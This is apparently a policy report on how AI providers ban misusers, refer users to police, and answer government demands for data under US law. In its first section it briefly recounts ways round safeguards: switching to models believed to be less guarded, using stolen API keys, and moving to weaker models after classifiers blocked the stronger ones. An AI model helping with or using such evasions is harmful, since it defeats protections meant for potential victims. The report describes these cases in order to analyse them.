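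Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the ban came too late to keep the platform from going into use. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and could produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. It runs on local models, so Anthropic could cut off further help with the design but could not switch the platform off.

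Other attackers stay with the same provider and use someone else's account. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that businesses use to connect to a model. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic points out that using stolen keys also hides the attacker, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Monitoring may then cast suspicion on the person or business whose key was stolen.

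Government warnings suggest that these are not isolated examples. In an assessment covering the period to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it almost certain that most cyber threat groups would focus on using or adapting commercial and open-source models, and that only the most capable states were likely to go further. In November 2026 the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The rise came after the half-year in which Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts. Those bans had evidently not stopped attackers from using AI, though there might have been more attacks without them.

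### What a delay is worth

Attackers who switch to an open-weight model usually have to accept a weaker one. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that such models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in October 2026. If providers could keep attackers off their best models, defenders would have about half a year to find and fix weaknesses before anyone with suitable hardware could get the same abilities.

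That advantage is temporary. If the gap was similar a year earlier, open models would have caught up with the version of Claude that the Chinese espionage group used by about spring 2026. The advantage also matters only for attacks that need the best models. The NCSC described the attacks of autumn 2026 as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Anthropic likewise found that the hackers it investigated relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. An open model six months behind the best models may be good enough for such attacks, and for writing messages for romance scams.

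A better example of a useful barrier comes from biology. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks asking Claude about experiments to adapt highly pathogenic bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the researcher had received mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In its view, a stronger model could have given much more help, so the restriction had an effect even though the researcher kept using Claude.

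One provider's strict monitoring may do little if a competitor has an equally capable model with fewer safeguards. The Chinese company Zhipu wanted to train its own model on the hacking abilities of leading US models. It tried Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards interfered, and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's best model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff chose those two models because they believed the safeguards were weaker.

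Warnings can be useful even after a banned user has found another model. OpenAI told Anthropic about suspicious political activity from Kenya, which led Anthropic to a user producing batches of 50 posts designed to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary people. A tip from Meta, the owner of Facebook, led OpenAI to a Russian-linked account whose articles about African politics appeared under the name of an apparently invented academic. Guru and colleagues shared some of their results with the telecoms company Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches, and Anthropic used the analysis to improve its classifiers. After a warning, even an organization that has never used Claude can block an attacker's web address or fix a security weakness.

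AI companies also receive information about misuse from outside researchers. Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from INPACT and its investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, not through its own monitoring. The operators were using Claude to write daily material for a radio station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had funded. After the tip, Anthropic used its logs to help investigate.

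### What outsiders have confirmed

Nearly all the evidence about what banned users did comes from the companies that banned them. These companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its selection as the "most notable and novel" activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. A success rate calculated from these cases would be misleading.

Outside sources support some of the details. The FBI and at least one law firm warned the public about another Cambodian scam in OpenAI's report, in which fake lawyers offered to recover money for fraud victims. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic had also seen a suspected Russian espionage group use. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported on a surveillance product much like one that Anthropic found a user building with Claude three years later. This evidence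 makes it more likely that the companies identified real operations, but it doesn't show how much damage the bans prevented. Measuring that would require following the operators and their victims after the accounts closed.

The companies also have an interest in how people interpret these cases. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that providing advanced biological abilities safely will require data retention, a policy that many of its business customers dislike. The chikungunya case partly supports this conclusion, because the platform had used a zero-retention service to hide its content. Yet the classifier blocked the grant request in real time, and Anthropic reports that the platform's users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans.

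## When do providers report users to the police?

If a provider's staff read a conversation and conclude that somebody may get hurt, they can report the user to the police without waiting for a legal demand. Banning the account alone does not protect anyone the user has threatened. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, says in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that every AI company sets its own policy on when to report.

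Usually nobody outside the company reads a threat typed into a chatbot, whereas someone who receives a threat by e-mail can call the police. If the company doesn't report the threat, probably nobody else will. But people also tell chatbots things they would never send to another person, and most of these are not plans to hurt anyone.

### The emergency exception

In the United States, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act limits what providers may do with users' communications. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) describes the exceptions that matter to AI companies. One lets a provider give data to the authorities if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury.

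The exception permits providers to disclose data without a warrant but never requires them to, so a provider that reads a conversation and does nothing has not broken this law. Police can also cite an emergency when they ask a company for data, but the company may refuse. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic received none in the second half of 2025. These figures do not include referrals.

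Lawmakers designed this framework for e-mail and messaging. In the second part of his study of chatbot privacy, published in June 2026, Christakis observes that companies now apply it to material that is unusually intimate and hard to interpret, and that they use classifiers for the initial assessment.

### What the companies say they will do

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A conversation can qualify even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a date, because OpenAI recognizes that someone may be dangerous without describing a full plan. This gives reviewers a lot of discretion, since those details would normally make a threat look imminent and credible.

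OpenAI's threshold for police reports concerns harm to other people. When users seem likely to harm themselves, ChatGPT is supposed to direct them to crisis services or people they trust. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, without showing them the conversation. Since July 2026, it has also alerted linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). A parent may be able to help when a police visit would make things worse.

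Anthropic's privacy policy covers what the company may share with the authorities, including on its own initiative. Under a separate policy, Anthropic insists on valid legal process when a government asks for data, unless it believes that an emergency may result in imminent physical harm or death.

| Rule | When it applies | Danger that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency exception | Disclosure without legal process | Immediate danger of death or serious physical injury |
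| OpenAI's referral policy, April 2026 | OpenAI contacts the police | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Anthropic's privacy policy, July 2026 | Anthropic shares a consumer's data | Serious harm to any person or to property |
| Anthropic's policy on government requests | A government asks without legal process | Emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death |

Anthropic's privacy policy has the broadest wording in the table and does not require that the harm be imminent. However, it sets out what the company is allowed to report, and staff may in practice report only a small part of that.

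Anthropic's policy of February 2025 let the company disclose data if it decided that this was "necessary to protect the health and safety of you or any other person", and that clause was still in force in January 2026. A comparison by ConductAtlas shows that the new version of 8 July 2026 names law enforcement as a possible recipient. The new version allows sharing when Anthropic believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property, or to deal with fraud "or other illegal activity".

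Anthropic summarized this change as "added clarity" about sharing with third parties. That is fair for threats to people, which the company could already report. The old clause also allowed any other disclosure permitted by law, a catch-all that the new one drops. But the explicit references to property and to illegal activity in general are new, and users who read the policy can now see that the police may receive their data.

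Damage to property alone does not fit the US emergency exception. To report it without a legal demand, Anthropic would presumably need a different exception, such as the user's consent. Technology companies usually seek consent through their privacy policies, but de Mello Barreto notes that lawyers often question whether this is enough.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools flagged a ChatGPT account for graphic descriptions of gun violence. Several of the staff who reviewed it urged the company's leaders to alert the local authorities. The leaders closed the account instead, and the user opened another. Harrison Dupré describes these events in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, based partly on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

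In February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She also wounded more than two dozen people before killing herself. The Logic reported that OpenAI told the police about her messages only after the shooting.

Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's representatives that month and complained that they had brought no substantial new safety measures. Within days, OpenAI said that it had since changed its rules and would have reported the messages to the police under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). In April its chief executive,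 Sam Altman, apologized to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Victims' families filed seven lawsuits within a week of the apology.

A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police already knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in the home, according to *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI. CIGI uses these facts to argue that AI companies lack the context to judge threats, because OpenAI had only the text of the chats. But the same facts are also a reason to have told the police, because an officer who knows there are guns in the writer's home can better judge a description of gun violence.

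In other cases a referral would have to be very fast. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had talked to ChatGPT about mass violence. According to chat logs that a Florida news site obtained, his last prompt before the shooting asked how to switch off his gun's safety. A reviewer would probably have opened that message too late, so only his earlier conversations could have given the police time to act.

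### Arrests in Florida and Brazil

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun, according to the arrest report. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, and the company contacted law enforcement. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies detained her at home without incident.

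The sheriff said the user later described using AI like a "diary". Court records list a felony charge under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, treats the arrest as a sign that Anthropic wants to avoid a repeat of Tumbler Ridge. That is plausible, although Anthropic had not commented publicly when the first reports appeared. OpenAI might well have referred the case too, even though its threshold sounds stricter, because the allegations include a named target and a new gun.

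It is less clear whether typing a threat into a chatbot should itself be a crime. Someone who writes the same words in a paper diary has not sent them to anybody. In this case, the sheriff's office saw the words only because Anthropic passed them on. Anthropic might have been right to report what it saw, whether a court were to find the woman guilty or decide that she was only venting.

The Brazilian case involved a much longer detention. A 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody before the authorities released him on 13 August 2026 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. These details come from *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement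 referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), which relays them from a news report that cites the BBC.

The man's lawyer denies his client's guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the missing replies could show that the man was writing fiction, or that ChatGPT steered him towards the subject. They could also count against him, for example if he kept asking after ChatGPT refused several times.

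Christakis also cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, France, as one example of what is at stake when providers report users to the police. Sending armed officers to someone's home puts everyone there at risk, even if the officers find nothing.

These cases are a poor guide to how often companies report innocent users or fail to report dangerous ones. When a company fails to report someone who then kills people, the mistake becomes public. If officers visit an innocent person and leave satisfied, or a quiet conversation with the police prevents an attack, the news media may never hear about it.

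### What the Brazilian case means for users outside the United States

The farmer was in Brazil, but OpenAI, a US company, decided whether his conversations were alarming enough to report, and it reported them to a US agency first. OpenAI volunteered the information, so no Brazilian court had to request it. Once the Ministry of Justice had it, what happened to him depended on Brazilian law, including how long he could be detained before trial.

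One consequence of this route for other users abroad is that the FBI may end up with a copy of their conversations even when the suspected crime has no connection to the United States. The reports on the Brazilian case do not mention what the FBI did with its copy. People who already worry about US agencies are unlikely to be reassured that the data reached their own government through one.

The same referral can have very different results depending on the country. Police in one country might knock on the user's door and ask a few questions, while police in another might detain the user for weeks or search the rest of the conversation for criticism of the government. OpenAI can set its own threshold for reporting violence, but it has little control over what foreign authorities do with a tip. It has not published a list of the countries whose authorities have received its referrals, directly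 or through the FBI.

Finally, a suspect abroad may find it hard to get the AI's replies if the local police hold only the prompts. The full conversation may exist only on the provider's servers in another country. The suspect may still have a copy in the app, unless the provider has banned the account or the police have taken the phone.

The alternative is for OpenAI to contact local police itself, without involving the FBI. That would be faster, but the company would need to know whom to call in each country and which police forces it could trust. Going through the FBI gives a second organization a chance to stop a weak report. How much protection this offers depends largely on whether the FBI checks such reports carefully or simply passes them on.

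### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or a little over two a day. It reported child sexual abuse material roughly 300 times as often in the first half of the year.

According to Rijo, OpenAI did not break the referrals down by country or agency, or reveal how many concerned threats to specific people and how many led to arrests or charges. It also gave no figures for any earlier quarter or for the number of users and conversations it had monitored. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether 200 reflects a careful company that reports only the worst cases or one that misses most of them, or whether OpenAI has become quicker to call the police since Tumbler Ridge.

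OpenAI also wrote that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories as support, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Neither is strong evidence for the claim. The farmer denies guilt through his lawyer. His 54-day detention also began around 20 June, counting back from his release, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter began.

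OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It is meant to explain how OpenAI detects, investigates and responds to violence, with anonymized examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans for violence.

An error rate would be the most useful addition to what providers disclose about referrals. In a study published in June, Christakis found that the criteria for referrals, their number and their error rates were almost entirely hidden from the public. OpenAI has since given one figure for the number of referrals, and its April policy outlines the criteria, but the error rate is still unknown. To calculate it, OpenAI would need the police to report how each case ended.

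### Should the law require companies to report threats?

After Tumbler Ridge, some Canadian politicians wanted a legal duty to report users to the police in certain cases, so that the decision would not be left to the companies. Such a duty would have applied to OpenAI's leaders in June 2025, when their staff were urging them to act. Companies would also treat users of different chatbots more consistently.

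The main objection is that companies would report too much. Laidlaw called reporting every suspicion "just not workable". CIGI points out that health-care professionals struggle to predict violence even when they know a patient's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons. An AI company typically has only fragments of text. A company that can be punished for staying silent but not for reporting needlessly will tend to report when in doubt.

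The earlier example of 100 million conversations illustrates the trade-off. After two automated checks, 81 real plans and about 1,000 harmless conversations reached human reviewers. Suppose that reviewers refer 90% of the real plans and 5% of the harmless conversations when they are free to use their judgement, but 98% and 50% when they are threatened with a fine.

| Reviewers' approach | Real plans referred | Harmless conversations referred |
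|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 73 | 50 |
| Afraid of a fine | 79 | 500 |

The duty would alert the police to six more real plans, but also to 450 more people who had planned nothing. Some people would accept that to prevent six shootings, but the police would have to investigate nearly five times as many reports and might give each one less attention. The reviewers' percentages are invented, so the example shows only the direction of the effect. If reviewers can easily tell the two groups apart, the duty would add far fewer reports of people who had planned nothing.

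A duty to report could reduce this problem by applying only to clear cases, such as a stated intention to attack a named place. It would then miss dangerous users who never mention a target or a time.

### A duty to report without a duty to search

US law requires providers to report any child sexual abuse material they find, but it does not require them to look for it. The lack of a duty to search has helped the law survive challenges under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government.

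The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies acting on their own. Under the private search doctrine, a company can examine its users' files and give the police what it finds without this counting as a government search. The amendment does apply if the government encourages or takes part in the search enough that a court treats the company as its agent. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" because providers are free not to search their users' data at all.

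If Congress ordered every AI provider to scan all conversations for violent plans, the law could make some dangerous people harder to convict. When a provider reported a user and prosecutors brought charges, the defence could argue that the provider was doing the government's work, so the scan was a government search of millions of people without a warrant. If the court agreed, it could exclude the conversation from the trial, and possibly also evidence that the police found because of it.

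The argument would succeed only if users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in what they tell a chatbot, and the courts have not settled this. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people generally lose this expectation when they voluntarily give information to a third party, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), however, it protected location records held by phone companies. De Mello Barreto identifies three factors that courts have taken from that decision: how revealing the data is, how much it covers, and whether its collection is inescapable and automatic. Chatbot conversations fit the first factor well because they can expose intimate thoughts directly, but they fit the third least well because people still choose what to type.

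A duty to report but not to scan avoids most of this constitutional risk, but it may give companies a reason not to look. A company that never scans for violent plans will find few to report. The company also avoids OpenAI's position after Tumbler Ridge, where families could sue over a warning that its own reviewers had read. De Mello Barreto compares Facebook's public feeds, where Meta finds and reports abuse images, with WhatsApp, where encryption prevents Meta from seeing them. AI companies could similarly keep themselves from seeing conversations by running models on users' devices.

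The number of child-abuse reports suggests that this incentive does not always stop companies from searching. OpenAI and Anthropic search for abuse images although no law requires them to. But hash matching is inexpensive and precise, and searching for violent plans is neither, so companies have more reason to avoid such searches if every finding brings a legal obligation.

### Records on the model of banking

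The second US model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain amounts. Banks challenged it, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto highlights three of the Court's reasons: the government could not see the records without legal process, the rules covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to fighting crime.

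An AI law along these lines would require providers to keep certain records, which the authorities could obtain only with a legal order. This would address one weakness of a reporting duty, because a company could not escape its obligations by deleting everything. It would also conflict with zero data retention, at least for the uses it covered.

De Mello Barreto suggests restricting such a system to catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Automated systems would look only for signs of these risks, providers would delete the records after a fixed period, and the police could not use them for other crimes. He also suggests independent oversight and a right for users to sue if their data is misused. These limits address many of the privacy objections, but the system would not cover a user like the one in Tumbler Ridge. Extending it to individual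 threats of violence would bring back the problem of interpretation. A bank can tell whether a transaction exceeds a set amount without knowing what the customer intends, but there is no equivalent test for a threat.

### Proposals in Canada and the United States

On 10 June 2026, the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) to create a Digital Safety Act and an accompanying commission. The bill covers AI chatbots as well as social media. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), it would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and introduce crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains that companies would also have to describe any protocols for alerting the police to serious risks and disclose how often they use them.

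As described there, the disclosure rule leaves the company to decide when to call the police. It would still produce regular counts whether or not a company wanted to publish them, which is more than OpenAI has promised. An Epoch Times opinion piece, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, predicts that the bill's unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more conversations and send more of them to the police. A regulator could reduce that pressure by making clear that it will not punish a reasonable decision not to report.

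Calls for stronger rules grew in September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

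In the United States, California's bill SB 1047 would have required AI developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but not to monitor users. The governor vetoed it. De Mello Barreto found in March 2025 that AI companies had legal ways to pass on threats but no clear obligation to do so.

Christakis favours adjusting the existing rules over replacing them. His nineteen recommendations combine policy, including law and companies' internal procedures, with technical designs that prevent providers from reading conversations. Better procedures could make a company's decision to call the police more consistent and easier to check, whereas the technical designs would leave the company no such decision to make. A company that can't read conversations can't report an innocent person by mistake, but it also can't warn anyone about a real attack.

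## What can intelligence agencies and courts compel a provider to hand over?

A provider can choose not to make a referral, but it generally has to obey a valid court order or intelligence directive, and the law may forbid it from telling the user. Much of the worry about compelled disclosure dates from June 2013, when journalists began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA).

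### What PRISM was

The first story, published on 5 June 2013, was about a secret order that required Verizon to give the NSA data about its customers' calls, such as the numbers and times. The next day, the Guardian and the Washington Post published slides about PRISM, which collected online content such as e-mails, chats, photos, files and video calls. The slides named nine services: Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, YouTube, Skype, AOL and Apple.

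PRISM operated under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), according to *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2023), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Section 702 lets agencies obtain the communications of non-Americans abroad from US providers without individual warrants.

One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of the companies, and early reports took this to mean that the NSA could search those servers at will. The companies denied giving the government direct access, and Apple said it had never heard of PRISM. The Washington Post soon softened its article. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog agency, explained that the government sent a company a "selector", such as an e-mail address, and the company had to hand over the messages to and from it.

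The companies' denials were therefore accurate but narrow. The NSA could not browse their servers through PRISM, but the companies were giving it their users' messages because the law required them to. Later leaks also showed the NSA intercepting data between the public internet and Google's cloud without going through Google.

### The legal tools

Police and prosecutors use subpoenas, court orders and warrants to investigate crimes. National Security Letters and Section 702 directives are for national security and intelligence work. Under the CLOUD Act, subpoenas, court orders and warrants also cover data that a US provider stores abroad.

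| Legal tool | Who approves it | Whose data it reaches | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | An agency, prosecutor or grand jury, usually without a judge | Any user's non-content data | Often, if the provider gives notice and no law or order forbids it |
| Court order | A judge, on less evidence than a warrant needs | Any user's non-content data, in more detail | As for a subpoena |
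| Search warrant | A judge who finds probable cause | Any user's content and non-content data | As for a subpoena |
| National Security Letter | A senior FBI official | Limited data about a user's identity and account | Usually not, because a gag order comes with it |
| Section 702 directive | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, under rules a secret court approves each year | Content and non-content data of non-Americans believed to be abroad | No, unless prosecutors use the evidence against them |
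| CLOUD Act demand | Whoever approves the underlying subpoena, order or warrant | Data the provider controls, in any country | As for the underlying demand |

A subpoena is the easiest of these to issue, and some agencies can write their own. The digital rights group EFF points out that if a company refuses such a subpoena, the agency must drop it or persuade a judge to enforce it. The user's protection may therefore depend on whether the company refuses.

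Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) accepts a subpoena for non-content data but requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. It tells users before it discloses their data unless the law prohibits this or exceptional circumstances apply, such as an emergency. xAI's policy is vaguer and lists a subpoena, court order or warrant as examples of "appropriate legal process".

US law probably requires the government to get a warrant for chatbot conversations, whatever the company's policy. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, bases this argument on the Stored Communications Act, which limits how the government can obtain stored messages. US courts have treated exchanges with websites, such as filling in a form, as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though the user is not writing to another person.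 On this reading, both a user's messages to a chatbot and the model's replies count as content.

The government seems to agree. A federal agent cited the same act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, and the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Pfefferkorn cautions that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form for e-mail.

### What the CLOUD Act changed

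Before 2018 it was unclear whether a US warrant could reach data on a foreign server. Microsoft had refused to hand over e-mails it stored in Ireland, and the dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act. The act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are, but it did not create a new kind of warrant or lower the standard of evidence. It also lets the United States make agreements under which foreign police can send their own orders directly to US companies.

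OpenAI Ireland provides the company's services to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Authorities outside Ireland must generally go through Irish legal channels to get those users' data, although OpenAI's policy allows direct disclosure in some cases. But if the US company controls the data that its Irish affiliate holds, a US court could order the US company to produce it. The policy does not explain how OpenAI would respond to such an order.

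### Why non-Americans abroad have less protection

To target an American journalist in Chicago who writes about US foreign policy, US intelligence agencies have to convince the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that there is probable cause to believe she is an agent of a foreign power. Under Section 702, they can target a Kenyan journalist in Nairobi who covers the same subject without a judge considering his case individually. They need only a reasonable belief that he is a non-American outside the United States, and a significant purpose of collecting foreign intelligence.

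The FISA court approves the programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification with the rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it. If the court approves it, the government can order providers to assist for up to a year.

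"Foreign intelligence" includes information about the conduct of US foreign affairs, which CSIS thinks could cover almost any activity. By spring 2026, the court had approved narrower categories: counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. A person can still become a target without being suspected of a crime. A diplomat, for example, could be targeted because of what he knows.

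The constitutional reason for the difference is that the Fourth Amendment does not protect non-Americans overseas. A 2022 executive order gives them some protection by limiting US electronic surveillance to what is "necessary" and "proportionate" for 12 listed objectives, but a president can change it without asking Congress. The gap is smaller in ordinary criminal cases. OpenAI, for example, requires a warrant for content regardless of the user's nationality.

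Much of the argument in Washington is about the messages that agencies collect when Americans write to a foreign target. Reformers want the FBI to get a warrant before searching for those messages. anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) observes that this would not help the Kenyan journalist, because the proposal covers only searches for Americans' communications.

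The number of Section 702 targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to 246,000 in 2022 and almost 350,000 in 2025, which is still far fewer than the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. When the programme collects a target's e-mail, it also exposes everyone who corresponds with the target. Collecting chatbot conversations would expose fewer other people because the target is usually the only human participant, though it would still expose anyone the target mentions or whose messages the target pastes in.

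### Is Section 702 still in force?

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. Congress had postponed the expiry from 20 April without agreeing on a longer renewal. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain valid until their own expiry dates. The FISA court reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

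Providers that resisted after the law lapsed, as some commentators expected, would have a weak legal position. The FISA court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses, and companies that comply are still protected from lawsuits. When a predecessor of Section 702 expired in 2008, the court ruled that it could still enforce directives issued beforehand.

In November, supporters of the programme wanted to restore it before the new Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports on a plan to put the renewal into the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes opposition from Senator Ron Wyden and others who want major reforms first. By early December, it was still unclear whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

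If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after March 2027, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. For users abroad, that would be a much bigger change than the proposed warrant rule. It might not last, since two senior senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

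### Does it cover AI companies?

Section 702 applies to "electronic communication service providers", which probably include chatbot companies. The definition has long covered services that let users send or receive electronic communications, and services that store or process data for the public. FISA borrows both categories from the laws that Pfefferkorn analyses, and she concludes that AI companies belong to at least one of them. If she is right, Section 702 could reach these companies even before Congress widened the definition in April 2024.

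Congress acted after a company successfully challenged a directive. The FISA court ruled in 2022 that one of the company's services fell outside the definition, and an appeals court agreed in 2023, according to emptywheel's *FISC Rules that [Redacted] Is Not Subject to FISA 702*. The company's name is redacted in the published opinions. The law firm ZwillGen concluded that a provider has a better chance of winning such a challenge if its service doesn't help users send or receive communications.

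The 2024 law added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It exempts places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme from the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the change reached "a dizzying range" of companies and organizations. An AI company that runs servers that store conversations would struggle to argue that the law does not cover it, and so might a data-centre operator that hosts somebody else's model.

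No published FISA court decision appears to concern a chatbot company, and a bill in Congress, S. 3893, would narrow the definition again. OpenAI, however, evidently considers these powers relevant to its business. In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, it explains that the US government can use FISA to request both content and non-content data.

### Have intelligence agencies collected chatbot conversations?

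There is no public evidence that a US intelligence agency has used Section 702 to collect conversations from an AI provider. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 national security requests for the second half of 2025. The count includes both FISA requests and National Security Letters, so even a number above zero would not prove that anyone had obtained a conversation.

The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the government classifies the court's orders and users get no notice. PRISM had been running for almost six years when Snowden revealed it. The public record does contain a small number of criminal cases in which investigators used warrants.

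### How a deleted chat can survive

Police can ask a provider to preserve a user's data while they apply for a warrant, and they don't need a judge's approval to do so. OpenAI keeps the data for up to 90 days and extends this by another 90 days on request. It may tell the user about a preservation request but does not promise to.

Suppose a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation on Monday and the police send a preservation request on Friday. If OpenAI has not yet erased the conversation, it would set aside a copy, which the police could later obtain with a warrant. Christakis argues that such requests quietly defeat the purpose of both the delete button and temporary chats.

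Newer chatbot features make each demand for data more revealing. A chatbot with a memory collects information about the user over months, and one that can send e-mails or book travel also keeps a record of what the user did.

### Warrants for anyone who typed a given prompt

With a reverse warrant, police start with a clue and ask a company who matches it, instead of starting with a suspect and asking for that person's data as they normally do. They use a geofence warrant to find out whose phones were near a crime scene, and a keyword warrant to find out who searched for a particular phrase. They would use a reverse-prompt warrant to find out who typed a particular thing into a chatbot.

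*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first known federal warrant to OpenAI. An undercover agent was chatting with the administrator of several child-abuse sites on the dark web, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the replies. Investigators did not know his name, so they asked OpenAI for the account behind those exchanges, including its other conversations and payment data. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet in response.

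Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited because the prompts and lengthy replies were distinctive enough to point to a single user. By contrast, a request for everyone who had asked about a certain poison might identify a murderer, but also crime writers, chemistry students and worried parents. OpenAI requires government requests to identify the account "unambiguously", which should rule out such a search, but it is unclear how firmly the company would defend that rule in court.

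Legal demands for user data can grow quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location data from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. An AI company could similarly protect its users by storing conversations on their devices, but it would then have less material to monitor for misuse.

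### What the geofence ruling means for chatbots

The US Supreme Court settled part of this question in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a warrant for data on every phone within 150 metres. Google first gave them anonymous location records for 19 users, then more detailed records for nine, and finally the names of three. Prosecutors charged one of the three, Okello Chatrie, with the robbery.

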